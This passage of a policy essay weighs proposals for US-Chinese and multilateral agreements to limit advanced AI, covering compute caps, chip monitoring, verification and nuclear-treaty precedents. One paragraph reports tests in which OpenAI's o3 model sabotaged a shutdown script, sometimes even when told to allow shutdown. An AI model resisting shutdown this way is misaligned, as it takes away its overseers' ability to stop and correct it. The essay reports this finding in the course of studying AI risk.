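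Trump has expressed something like both of Katzke and Futerman's main beliefs. At his press conference after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and also that it "may be too super". But the argument works only for governments that take seriously both the advantage of getting superintelligence first and the danger it poses. Officials who thought it was far off, or easy to control, would have little reason to give up a lead.

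#### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement and break it. They think the rule of law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. Their evidence about China comes mainly from trade agreements, where cheating is tempting but getting caught is much less dangerous than it would be between nuclear-armed rivals.

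They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind in models and chips. This objection is serious even if China never cheats, because an equal cap on training would stop the United States while China caught up, ending a lead of perhaps six months to a year. Americans who fear the next generation of models may accept that loss, but those who mainly fear China will not.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They are right about how people use a model, but training a very large one takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They say nobody can inspect or cap these inputs, yet they also describe chip-making machines and electricity as points at which the United States could hold China back. If the United States can track such inputs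 well enough to deny them, inspectors should be able to track at least some of them for a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg's examples also show why some people want an agreement. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg accept that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but the responses they prefer, better American AI and pressure on China's supply chain, would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory.

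The understandings reached so far cannot settle this dispute. Neither China nor the United States has given up enough to gain much by cheating, so compliance now would be little evidence that either would comply with a limit on training.

### What would a treaty to halt superintelligence contain?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025).

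The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed. Starting with these two countries would bring most of the relevant chips under the agreement at once, but the coalition would still need the countries that make chips or host foreign companies' data centres.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit, and people could keep using today's AI for ordinary purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the 10²⁴ limit.

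The draft would also stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the cap ineffective. This research ban is the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish.

Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. To verify compliance, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and check how they were used at large sites. To detect banned research, inspectors would rely more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

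Some arithmetic shows why the threshold for chips is so low. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fifteen of them would take more than five years to reach the cap, so a cluster just below the threshold poses little danger. But 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in a month. Such a site would use roughly a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Inspectors would therefore depend on records of who holds each chip, which still have large gaps. They would first need to count chips worldwide, and owners could hide some during the count.

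Members would stop supplying AI chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty. If one of those countries appeared to be developing superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its programme. The threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed one could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent. Members would also have to act on uncertain intelligence about what was happening inside a building.

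Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this. The idea has some support in the United States, where Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But it is far from current policy, and both governments would have to abandon much of what they are now building data centres to do. At the 40 per cent rate, Huawei's site at Horinger could in theory reach the proposed cap in about nine hours, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in under 40 minutes.

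### Could middle powers act first?

Countries without leading AI companies don't have to wait for the United States and China to act. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries form a coalition whose members restrict their own research, accept inspections and use trade restrictions to push others to join. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive, until even the two powers had reason to join.

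Middle powers have some leverage, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply equipment and components that the leading AI companies cannot easily replace. But all three rely on American military protection, the Netherlands through NATO. So far Washington has mostly been the one applying pressure, persuading the Netherlands and Japan to limit their sales to China. A coalition strong enough to coerce the United States would probably need most of the European Union, Japan and South Korea to act together and keep doing so while Washington retaliated.

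China's World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to spread AI rather than restrict it. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government with few chips may see a ban on larger models as a way to preserve other countries' lead.

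### Do deals among leading powers spread?

Earlier agreements suggest that other countries often follow, but important ones may stay out. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries joined them. France and China refused because they were still building their arsenals. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

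The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew largely out of American and Soviet drafts, and nearly every country eventually joined. States that gave up the bomb could receive help with civilian nuclear power in return. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Each had enemies nearby and did not trust a worldwide promise to protect it from them.

A similar bargain for AI might offer chips or access to advanced models in exchange for accepting limits. This could answer Pakistan's objection, but Dodge and Hochberg warn that sharing technology can spread the danger. They cite the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, some of whose technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A general-purpose model would be even easier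 to repurpose, although its supplier could cut off online access, whereas Canada could not take back its reactor.

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows what can happen when a major supplier stays outside. It grew from seven members to 35, but China is not one of them. The regime's rules made the United States reluctant to export large armed drones, while China sold such drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules so that its companies could compete. An AI coalition that left out a country able to make good chips or models could face the same pressure to loosen its rules.

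Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. This would avoid asking most of the world to endorse a bargain already made by two powers. It would also put off the hardest subject, limits on the most capable systems, while companies kept training them.

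### What would a US-Chinese deal leave out?

Russia's armed forces already use AI in drones over Ukraine, but Russia is not a party to any of the three understandings. It had an opportunity to join the discussion when Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the day Trump and Xi reached their understanding. In a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but did not mention AI.

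Bringing in Russia might create new difficulties. According to Global Times, China considers three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two. In AI, by contrast, Russia would be the weakest of the three. Each country could resist equal limits in a field where it was behind, or demand concessions in one field in return for accepting limits in the other.

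The planned memorandum between the American and Chinese armed forces is the part of the record most relevant to a regional conflict. It could help officers handle a collision between uncrewed ships near Taiwan. But Taiwan's forces, which might be the first to encounter a Chinese drone, would not be a party to the memorandum.

In South Asia, a US-Chinese deal could help indirectly if it reduced the forces that India fears. In the earlier example of a regional cap, India could accept a limit of 40 units once China cut its force from 100 to 60. Suppose China in turn wants two-thirds of what the United States has. If an agreement cut the American total from 150 units to 90, China would make that cut, and both neighbours could accept the cap. Real governments would not respond this predictably, and India would want proof that China had cut its forces near the Himalayas and not only on the Pacific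 coast. A promise to keep humans involved would not have the same effect, because it does not reduce anyone's forces.

The United States and China could influence more conflicts by agreeing to limit their arms exports. Both export drones to the Middle East, and they could promise not to supply any that choose their own targets. Each would have reason to make the promise jointly, because it would worry about losing customers to the other. But Turkey, Iran and Israel also make military drones, and armies could buy from them instead.
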